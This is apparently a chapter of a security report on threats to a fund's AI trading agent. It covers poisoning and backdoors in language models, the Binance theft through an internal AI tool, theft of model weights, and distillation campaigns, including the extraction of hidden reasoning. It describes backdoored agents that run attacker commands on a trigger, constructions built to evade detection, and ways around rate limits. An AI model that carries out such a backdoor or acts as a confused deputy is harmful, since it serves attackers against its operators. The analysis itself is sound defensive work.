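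In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of documents planted in the training data, rather than their percentage of it. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning with 250 documents worked at every size, while 100 documents were not enough. Researchers had previously measured the threat as a percentage, which made larger models look safer because an attacker would have to plant more pages to reach the same percentage of a larger collection.

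The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers trained the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the poisoned share for the largest model was

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × 13 billion) ≈ 0.00016%

Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The finished models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. In the fund, this backdoor would stop the agent from producing usable orders (an attack on availability) but would not let the attacker choose a trade.

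Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of finished models and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This is relevant if the fund fine-tunes its model on its own trading records, because an insider could add poisoned examples to them.

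Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a more dangerous backdoor can survive clean post-training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent ran a command that downloaded and started a program of the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a model with 4 billion parameters did this for 92.7% of test requests. A request counted if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. This measure is generous, because a request that led the agent to run the command in only 8% of tries would still have a 93% chance of counting. The poisoned models scored 58.5% on general knowledge and reasoning tests and the clean model scored 58.3%, so these tests did not reveal the backdoor.

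The most effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. A rare string of symbols reached only 10.5%. The attacker also does not have to deliver an ordinary trigger like the file path, because it already appears in the victim's work. In a trading agent, the equivalent might be a company name that appears in genuine headlines every day, though these experiments did not involve trading.

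At a share of 0.1%, the attack used 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens (250 documents) in Souly and colleagues' successful attack. The largest model still ran the command in some tests when the share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier study's total.

It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues' success rate rose from 13.1% on a model with 600 million parameters to 92.7% on one with 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite pattern when it tested planted public discussions that made models favour one named entity over another, with no trigger. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. Post-training may dilute a general preference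 more easily than a specific response to a trigger, but neither paper tested both kinds of poisoning on the same models.

Restarting the agent does not remove the backdoor, because the agent loads the same weights again. Training a replacement on the same collection of pages could plant the backdoor again, so the developer has to find the poisoned pages first.

### Backdoors in the weights

Someone who trains the fund's model, or can replace the file containing its weights, can plant a backdoor directly. Comparing the file with the developer's published fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents) would reveal a later swap, but not a backdoor the developer planted.

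*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical test can find a backdoor in a model. In its example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model performs well when the bank tests it on past applications. Snoogle then secretly sells a service that tells rejected customers how to change a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to guarantee approval.

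Honest training produces a model *h*. Snoogle's training produces a model *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, Snoogle can turn any application *x* into a very similar *x′* for which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*,

|Pr[*D*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]| is negligible

Here *D* outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored. Under this definition, any test practical to run flags the backdoored model almost exactly as often as an honestly trained one. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time grows explosively with the size of the model. The paper proves two versions of the result, which differ in what the bank can examine.

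#### When the bank can only ask questions

The first version is black-box, meaning that the bank can submit applications and see the answers. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, including digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. Snoogle adds a signature check to the model that overrides the normal decision when part of an application contains a valid signature. The bank could submit applications for years without producing a valid signature by accident. The construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but it doesn't hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights.

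#### When the bank can see everything

In the second, white-box version, the bank can inspect the weights and the training data. This version covers a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random numbers by design. Snoogle trains the network honestly on the bank's data but generates those random numbers with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an application reverses the effect of the whole layer, which reverses the decision. Distinguishing the pattern from real randomness would require efficiently solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working code for this version.

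This second backdoor also has weaknesses. Anyone who has both an altered application and the original can get the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also note that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work at least as well as the ones the key provides. In the loan example, customers with enough technical skill wouldn't need to pay Snoogle.

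#### How far the theorem reaches

A modern language model has many layers, and training changes all of them, so the white-box proof does not cover the fund's model. Newer work by Bogdanov and colleagues comes somewhat closer. They planted backdoors in deep networks such that the backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance, the same measure that limits how well filters can detect false news. Even a test with unlimited computing power would therefore do little better than guessing at telling the two apart. Their proof requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs.

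*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor tested in standard image classifiers. It succeeded more than 93% of the time on one common set of images, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. However, the proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has added random noise, rather than with the original itself. The backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and a buyer who knew the original score might notice the drop.

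The evidence for undetectable backdoors is weaker for language models. Choudhary and colleagues describe one construction that covers them, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. Another hides cryptographic functions in a model's weights, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that it isn't fully undetectable to someone who can inspect the weights. The fund therefore has no proof that its model could contain a practical, undetectable backdoor, but it also can't treat a clean test result as proof that the model has no backdoor.

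#### Defences that don't depend on detection

The theorem doesn't rule out preventing a backdoor or making it harmless. The bank could require Snoogle to prove that it ran an agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the bank supplied or could check. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself, and this approach doesn't suit a bank that hired Snoogle to choose the procedure.

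Another option is to add random noise to each application and average the model's answers. This defeats triggers that are much smaller than the noise, but Snoogle can design a larger trigger if it knows how much noise the bank will add. More training on clean data is unreliable too. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build a network that such training leaves unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues found that the training weakened their backdoor in some tests but not others.

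Backdoors planted only through poisoned examples are easier to expose. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that they cannot have the same cryptographic protection. If a model can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, perhaps by suffering the attack first. The proof also assumes that the rule enters only through the labels on examples, whereas Hu and colleagues' most successful poison explained the rule in ordinary prose.

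In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proposed removing backdoors without looking for them. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the results. The program never receives *x* and *y* together, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a wrong answer for that pair. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

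The method works when the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. Nobody has such a formula for the right response to a news story, so the fund can't use the method on its language model. The method might work on a smaller model that scores shares from financial figures, if the true relationship is close to a weighted sum.

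## Taking over the people and accounts around the model

The accounts, computers and keys around a model can be a better target than the model itself. An attacker with the order tool's password can send an order without needing the expertise to plant a backdoor in the fund's model or having to wait for its trigger. The password also works every time until the fund changes it, whereas a false news report may not change the agent's decision.

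Credentials, such as passwords, cryptographic keys and tokens (strings of characters that programs use as passwords), prove to a computer system who is making a request. A system that checks only the credential can't tell the credential's owner from a thief. Attackers often get credentials through social engineering, or deceiving people into giving access or running harmful software. The person they deceive rarely controls any money, so they use that person's computer to break into a colleague's, and repeat this process, called lateral movement, until they reach someone who does.

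The signing service, which authorises transfers, is the most valuable part of the fund's systems for an attacker to reach. A cryptocurrency transfer is valid if it carries a digital signature made with the wallet's private key, and no bank can reverse it. A thief can either copy the key or get the service to sign a transfer that nobody at the fund wanted.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers used a signing service in this way to steal about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published its first full account on 3 November, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars, adds details from a person familiar with the incident.

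In June, an operations engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked a search ad and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers. He had been looking for an AI coding tool, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*. Binance's security team noticed something wrong, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then the attackers knew his job and who worked with him.

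In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another Binance engineer through a genuine job site. A supposed human resources manager interviewed him first, and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win his trust. He then had an interview with the fake company's "chief executive". Near the end, he was told to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. Setting it up ran hidden software that replaced part of a genuine developer tool and connected the computer to the attackers' server. The computer's security software did not recognise the hidden software.

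On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers. One belonged to the operations engineer they had infected in June, and the other to a programmer on the wallet team. On the operations engineer's computer they found a token for deploying containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers.

The attackers waited nine days. On 29 October, between 17:15 and 19:56 UTC, they logged on to the wallet programmer's computer, deployed a container with the operations engineer's credentials and started a malicious script. The script targeted the wallet-signing service, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). At 20:05 five of Binance's hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly, began sending XRP, a cryptocurrency,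 to the attackers. By 20:09 they had sent 233.46 million XRP. Bitcoin and other currencies followed.

#### Why the keys didn't need stealing

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains why the attackers did not need one. An exchange's hot wallets pay customers around the clock with no person approving each payment. The wallet at the centre of the theft had already sent 18.9 million transactions, and Binance's systems signed the attackers' transfers as well.

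Ethereum, the network behind another large cryptocurrency, lets the owner of an account give a program on the network some control over it, and that control lasts beyond a single payment. According to Onchain Diary, the attackers also used the signing service to give their own program partial control of a hot wallet. This probably explains why suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers.

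Binance had divided the power to sign for that wallet among several parties. This technique, called multi-party computation, protects against a thief who copies the key material from one machine. But it also meant that no single key could cancel the delegation, so Binance had to work out a new procedure while the unauthorised transfers continued. The last one came at 23:56, almost four hours after the first, and Binance removed the delegation 14 minutes later.

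#### The loss and the suspects

Binance put the affected assets at $6.34 billion, of which about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Freezing stops the thieves from spending the money but doesn't return it to Binance, which promised to cover its customers' losses. The remaining $3.5 billion helps explain the attackers' patience. Even if they thought they had only a 0.1% chance of keeping that much, their expected gain would have been $3.5 million.

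Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the theft and asked exchanges to block the stolen funds. TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, also named the group. North Korea denies the accusation. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of the country's leader, called it a "grave political provocation", according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

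### What the AI tool could do

The attackers could use Binance's internal AI tool from the job-seeking engineer's computer, and it helped them reach two of his colleagues. But as Onchain Diary points out, Binance did not explain in its report how they used it. The published accounts also don't describe the tool's permissions or establish whether it could act without an employee's approval. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

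Several explanations fit these facts. The tool may have had permission to run commands on employees' computers, for example to fix faults. The attackers could then have asked it to do something on a colleague's computer that the job-seeking engineer had no right to do. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has more authority than the person giving it orders and doesn't check whether that person is entitled to use that authority. Or the tool may have kept files or memories that several employees' sessions shared, as the ElizaOS trading agents did, and the attackers may have planted something there to reach the wallet engineers. It's also possible that the tool had an ordinary software flaw and that its language model, if it used one, played no part.

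Each explanation calls for a different fix. Narrower permissions would help against a confused deputy, separate memories against planted files, and a routine software update against an ordinary flaw. The rebuilt access controls suggest that permissions were part of the problem, but the company might well have replaced them as a precaution after losing $6 billion.

### Was this an attack on an AI system?

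Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool made this theft new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. In his view, security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with their own AI but have seldom asked what hackers can do with the victim's. He calls this the first large incident to raise the second question in public.

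His list also supports the opposing view, that ordinary credential theft explains what happened. The security researcher Michael Barnhart told Reuters that fake job interviews are a well-known technique. Donnelly reports that Bitget, another exchange, lost $387 million "the same way" in September. He wrote this before Binance published its account of the AI tool, so "the same way" refers to how the money left, not how the attackers got in. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) reports that some experts think North Korean hackers now use AI models to choose targets and write convincing messages. But a patient person could have done everything Binance described.

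The two views are compatible, because Segal's is about what was new and the other is about what caused the loss. They would conflict only over whether the attackers could have reached the wallet engineers without the AI tool. The timing is weak evidence on that question. The attackers gained control of the job-seeking engineer's computer sometime in September but took over his colleagues' computers only on 20 October, at least 20 days later. Perhaps the usual routes were blocked and they needed the tool, or perhaps they spent those weeks studying the network and then picked the most convenient of several routes. They would probably have found another way eventually, because lateral movement is much older than AI tools and they had already infected the operations engineer once without one.

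The theft is better described as an attack through an AI system than as an attack on one. Nothing published suggests that an AI decided where Binance's money went, or that anyone fooled a model into approving a transfer. The theft is therefore poor evidence about how easily a trading agent can be misled. But the fund also has a signing service, engineers who can change it, and internal software that those engineers trust, and the theft is much better evidence about the risks there.

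### Where the fund's system ends

A useful definition of "the AI system" includes anything that would let whoever controlled it place an order, release a payment or change what the agent does. That covers the order tool and the signing service, the system that installs new versions of both, the computers of everyone who can use that system, and any AI assistant that can act on those computers. If the fund's managers count only the model and its instructions, they will test those and overlook the laptop from which an engineer can replace the order tool.

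This boundary could soon take in the whole company. At Binance it reached a long way. The published accounts place two of the three engineers on the wallet team, but not the one who was looking for a job. His computer mattered because it could reach the AI tool, which somehow led to people who could reach the wallets. The fund can shrink the boundary by removing connections. An office assistant that can only read public documents falls outside it, but permission to manage laptops would bring that assistant inside.

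Intruders can also exploit the fund's trading agent if any employee can send it requests and it can request payments that those employees can't. An attacker with one employee's password can then try to make the agent request such a payment, which is known as a confused deputy attack.

The Binance case applies only partly to the fund. Brian Peretti, a former chief technology officer at the US Treasury, said in Claims Journal that regulation requires the banks on both sides of a payment to run checks meant to stop suspicious transfers and keep them traceable. He could not see how anyone would move $6 billion out of a bank. So a fund that keeps its cash at a bank and its shares with a broker should be harder to empty in an evening than a set of hot wallets. Those checks offer less protection against bad trades. An intruder who controls the order tool could make the fund buy thinly traded shares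 from an accomplice at inflated prices, and each purchase would look to the bank like payment for a normal trade.

### Where the chain might have broken

The attackers had to complete several steps in sequence, so Binance had several chances to stop them. None of the measures below would have been certain to work.

| Point in the chain | What might have broken it | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
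| Tampered download, June | Letting engineers install only software that the company has checked | Programmers need new tools constantly and look for ways around such rules |
| After the June infection | Assuming that the attackers now knew the wallet team, and watching its computers more closely | The next infection was on another engineer's computer |
| Coding assignment, September | Opening outside code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards | The engineer has to remember to do it, and a determined attacker may find a way out |
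| AI tool, 20 October | Giving the tool no power over colleagues' computers | The tool may not have had such power in the first place |
| The nine days before the theft | Searching for intruders | The malware had already escaped the security software |
| New container, 29 October | Requiring a second engineer to approve each deployment | The attackers controlled two engineers' computers and might have approved it themselves |
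| Signing, 29 October | Delaying large payments to unfamiliar addresses | Attackers can split payments, and a delegation of control isn't a payment |
| Response, 29 October | Rehearsing how to cancel a delegation | The first wallets had lost their XRP within four minutes |

Several of these measures rely on engineers' computers being trustworthy, so one infection can defeat more than one of them. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work.

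Training is missing from the table because Binance already had some. Its red team, a group of employees who attack the company with its permission, had posed as job recruiters to test colleagues before the theft, as LCX, a smaller exchange that publishes industry news, reported. Binance also counted 57 suspected North Korean attempts that it had detected and stopped during 2026. Training of this kind lowers the chance that any one person falls for the trick, but the attackers can keep trying different people. Suppose it gets that chance down to 1%. If attackers approach 40 people at the fund, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one is deceived is

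1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

At a company where they can approach 200 people, it is 87%. The fund therefore has to plan for an infected computer even if its staff are careful.

The fund also needs to find out quickly when someone has made a mistake. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a recruiter was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. He doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. Making that promise would cost the fund almost nothing.

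## Stealing the model or copying what it does

The attackers at Binance took money, and a company soon notices when money is missing. An intruder with similar access to the fund could copy the agent instead, and the fund might not notice until its trades began to go wrong, or might never notice.

An attacker might want to copy four things, the most obvious being the model's weights. The second is the model's abilities, some of which can be reproduced without the weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The third is what the model's builders learned along the way, such as which training methods worked. The fourth is the fund's own secrets: the agent's instructions, the strategy behind them, the fund's positions and the orders it is about to place.

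The things a thief might want differ greatly in size, which affects how easily a thief can take them. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. The agent's instructions might fill twenty pages, and an employee can leave with a useful piece of know-how in their head.

### What an attacker can do with a copy

An attacker with a copy of the agent can test hundreds of false reports privately and publish only one that worked. Without a copy, the attacker has to test them on the real agent in public, and each failure goes into the fund's records and may lead someone to tighten the checks.

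The copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose one draft in ten would make the real agent sell. Suppose also that the copy reacts as the agent would to 90% of the drafts that work and 90% of those that don't. If a draft works on the copy, the chance that it also works on the agent is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

compared with 10% for an untested draft. A poor copy that matches only 70% of the time still raises the chance to about 21%. With the real weights an attacker can get close to certainty, but only by giving the model the same instructions, memory and positions as the fund does.

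Rehearsal works against fraud detection too. A bank's fraud model scores each payment, and the bank blocks those that score too high. A thief who experiments on the live system risks losing a stolen account with every mistake, but one who has the model can vary the amount and timing privately until the score is low enough, then send one payment. If the fund's signing service relied on such a model, it would keep producing scores after the theft, but they would do little to stop that thief.

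A copy can also reveal what the fund is about to do. Selling 200,000 shares at once moves the price, so the agent might spread the sale over several hours. Someone running a copy on the same news could predict the remaining sales and sell short before most of them reached the market. On the earlier figures, a $2 million short position earns about $60,000 when the price falls 3%. Doing this weekly would earn about $3 million a year, while the fund got slightly worse prices and attributed them to bad luck. The thief would need to know the fund's positions as well as the weights, because otherwise they may know that the agent wants to sell but not whether it has 2,000 shares or 200,000.

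### Stealing the weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, set out what became the standard framework for protecting weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. They sorted these into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
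- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example through a forgotten copy with weaker protection
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- reaching isolated networks and eavesdropping
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- compromising suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people

The researchers focused on weights because they are the product of all the spending on computing, data and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. Owners can't recall a leaked copy. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

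The experts scored how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. The researchers then defined five security levels, one to withstand each class.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Measures that mark the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Precautions that almost every technology company takes, such as updating software |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Good industry practice applied throughout the company |
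| 3 | A criminal group of about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and software that lets people use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency: about 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Much stricter isolation of the computers that hold the weights, and tight control of buildings and suppliers |
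| 5 | A state's top-priority operation: about 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, physical caps on outgoing data, and special hardware that runs the model without releasing its weights |

The criminal group imagined earlier could justify spending $1 million, which puts it at the top of the third class. Level 3 is therefore a sensible minimum for the fund if its weights are secret. The fund would need level 4 or 5 to stop a state that badly wanted its model, and few funds of this size could afford that.

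The feasibility scores are expert judgments, and the experts agreed far more about ordinary hacking than about spying and break-ins. They also agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. RAND expects its assessments to tend to be too low, because victims discover only some state operations and disclose even fewer. Each score is for a single attempt against an average technology company, and attackers can try more than once.

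#### Limits on outgoing data

Size is the defender's main advantage here. Suppose the fund's model has 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes. The agent's orders and payment requests are tiny, so the fund could cap everything leaving those servers at 100 megabytes a day. Copying the weights through that connection would take

200,000 MB / 100 MB per day = 2,000 days

or about five and a half years. A thief can shrink the file by rounding each number to half a byte, which makes the copy slightly worse, but the transfer still takes 500 days. The fund would have all that time to find the thief or replace the model.

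The cap works only if it covers every way out. It doesn't stop someone who carries off a disk or finds a backup on an unprotected server. It also doesn't protect small secrets, since twenty pages of instructions would transfer in under a second. AI companies have a harder problem than the fund because, as RAND points out, commercial models have to stay online to answer customers, which limits how far a company can isolate them.

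#### How far the laboratories have got

AI companies keep most details of their security private, so outsiders can't place them precisely on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic limited how much data could leave the systems that hold its model weights and required a second person to approve access to the weights. It intended these protections to stop criminals and most insiders, but not the most capable states.

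### Copying abilities through distillation

Distillation needs no break-in. The copier asks the original model, or "teacher", many questions and trains a "student" to answer as it does.

1. **Choose the questions.** They should exercise the abilities the copier wants. To copy a trading agent, someone might use past news reports together with prices and holdings.
2. **Collect the answers.** The copier sends the questions to the teacher and stores the replies, including any reasoning it shows.
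3. **Discard poor answers.** Software can check replies to mathematics and coding questions automatically. Other subjects need a person or another model to judge them.
4. **Train the student.** The student is usually a model that already writes well. Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's replies more probable.
5. **Compare and repeat.** Where the student still does worse than the teacher, the copier asks more questions of that kind.

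For a question *x* and a teacher's reply made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the fourth step tries to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, having seen the question and the reply so far. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to *L*. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the addition to 0.11. Repeated over millions of tokens, these adjustments bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's.

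A student model learns much more from a page of reasoning that ends in "sell" than from the word "sell" alone, because the reasoning shows which evidence mattered and in what order the teacher model used it. Developers have found that smaller models reason better after training on such pages, which is why AI companies now hide much of their models' reasoning from customers.

The teacher can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In some of these exchanges, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which makes the student more likely to produce answers that score well. The student then learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the teacher's wording.

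The quality of a copy depends on which questions the copier asked the original model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distilled models can appear to match the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. In the same memo, he argued that companies relying on distillation should have little confidence in their models' reliability, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. He had a political reason to play down the copies, but his technical point is reasonable because a distilled model may do badly on questions unlike those in its training. However, an attacker who only wants to rehearse false news reports can limit the questions to news reports.

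#### The leak of hidden reasoning

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's customers got hold of reasoning that the company meant to hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that they manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning in a form they could read, and did not break the company's encryption or enter a database.

OpenAI saw the first activity in a distillation attack on 1 July, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, the number of users had reached 15,000. OpenAI banned accounts, tightened sign-up and fixed the flaw. It attributed a core group of the accounts to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. It published no evidence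 for this and said it was withholding more information for security reasons.

There may have been more than one route. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. In October the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction, the process that shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw let researchers move reasoning between models, which could make distillation cheaper. OpenAI says that other companies' models have the weakness used in July.

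The fund's log of the agent's reasoning would be more useful to someone trying to copy the agent than a list of its trades, because the reasoning explains the strategy behind each trade.

### The American accusations and the replies

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

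They describe several ways the companies got access. Some requests went through cloud providers or resellers that hide who sent them, and others through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that get around the American companies' ban on users in China. The companies seeking access also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used software that switched to another route when one stopped working.

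The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, which is a stronger claim than saying the companies used it. Pretraining a leading model takes trillions of tokens, so billions of distilled tokens are a small share of that data. They could still matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use much less data. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

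Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 came out early in 2025. Later versions of V3 could have used both, so this may be careless drafting rather than a false accusation. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

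China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry defended distillation in general, but the agencies accept that it is a legitimate technique and object instead to disguised accounts and broken terms of use. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

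Kratsios had made an earlier version of the charge in July, when he accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a leading model in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. These dates are evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but they don't rule out a short final round of training on them. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the company also pointed to the lack of evidence at the time.

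Anthropic has given the best public account of how the copiers were identified. It cites internet addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and confirmation from other companies that saw the same behaviour. These are good grounds for saying that many accounts worked together, but outsiders can't check whether a particular company was behind them without the underlying records.

### Why limits slow a patient customer but don't stop one

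An AI company can limit how many questions each account asks. If a copier needs *N* answers and has *k* accounts that may each ask *q* questions a day, collecting them takes

*N* / (*k* × *q*) days

With a limit of 100 questions a day, one account would need 1,500 days to complete a campaign of 150,000 questions, and twenty accounts would need 75. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and replaced banned ones. With that many accounts, each would have to ask fewer than eight questions. In the July campaign, the 4,000 users sent an average of four suspicious requests each over the two busiest days, so any limit low enough to catch them would have been too strict for ordinary customers to tolerate.

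The provider can look for coordination instead. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, and sharing information between companies to reveal campaigns split among several providers. This works against a copier in a hurry, but a patient one can open a few accounts under different names, pay the bills and ask questions that a real business might ask. Answers that are useful to a business are also good training material. Detection here has the same limit as text filters. As the copier's questions become more like those of other customers, the total variation distance between the two groups shrinks, and so does the best possible detector's advantage over guessing.

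Slowing down attempts to copy the model is still worthwhile, because a copy that takes four years to make will resemble a model that is no longer in use. Requiring proof of identity makes each account harder to get, and hiding the model's reasoning means an attacker learns less from each answer.

The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers to make their training data worse. If the fund rented its model, the provider could mistake it for a copier, because a trading agent that starts at full volume on its first day looks much like the behaviour the agencies want providers to flag. The agent could then receive slightly worse answers without warning, and the fund would trade on them.

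Courts may not help much either. According to LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, trade secret law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. LawAI considers hidden reasoning a different case, and OpenAI says the July campaign extracted hidden reasoning.

Unlike an AI company, the fund doesn't sell its agent's answers, so it can deny almost everyone the access that distillation needs. Only employees, and perhaps the broker, can see what the agent decided. An outsider who posts false news and watches the share price gets only one unclear sign at a time of how the agent reacted. The fund would lose this advantage if it let clients question the agent. A bank's fraud model is more exposed, since every customer learns whether a payment went through.

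### Know-how, strategy and positions

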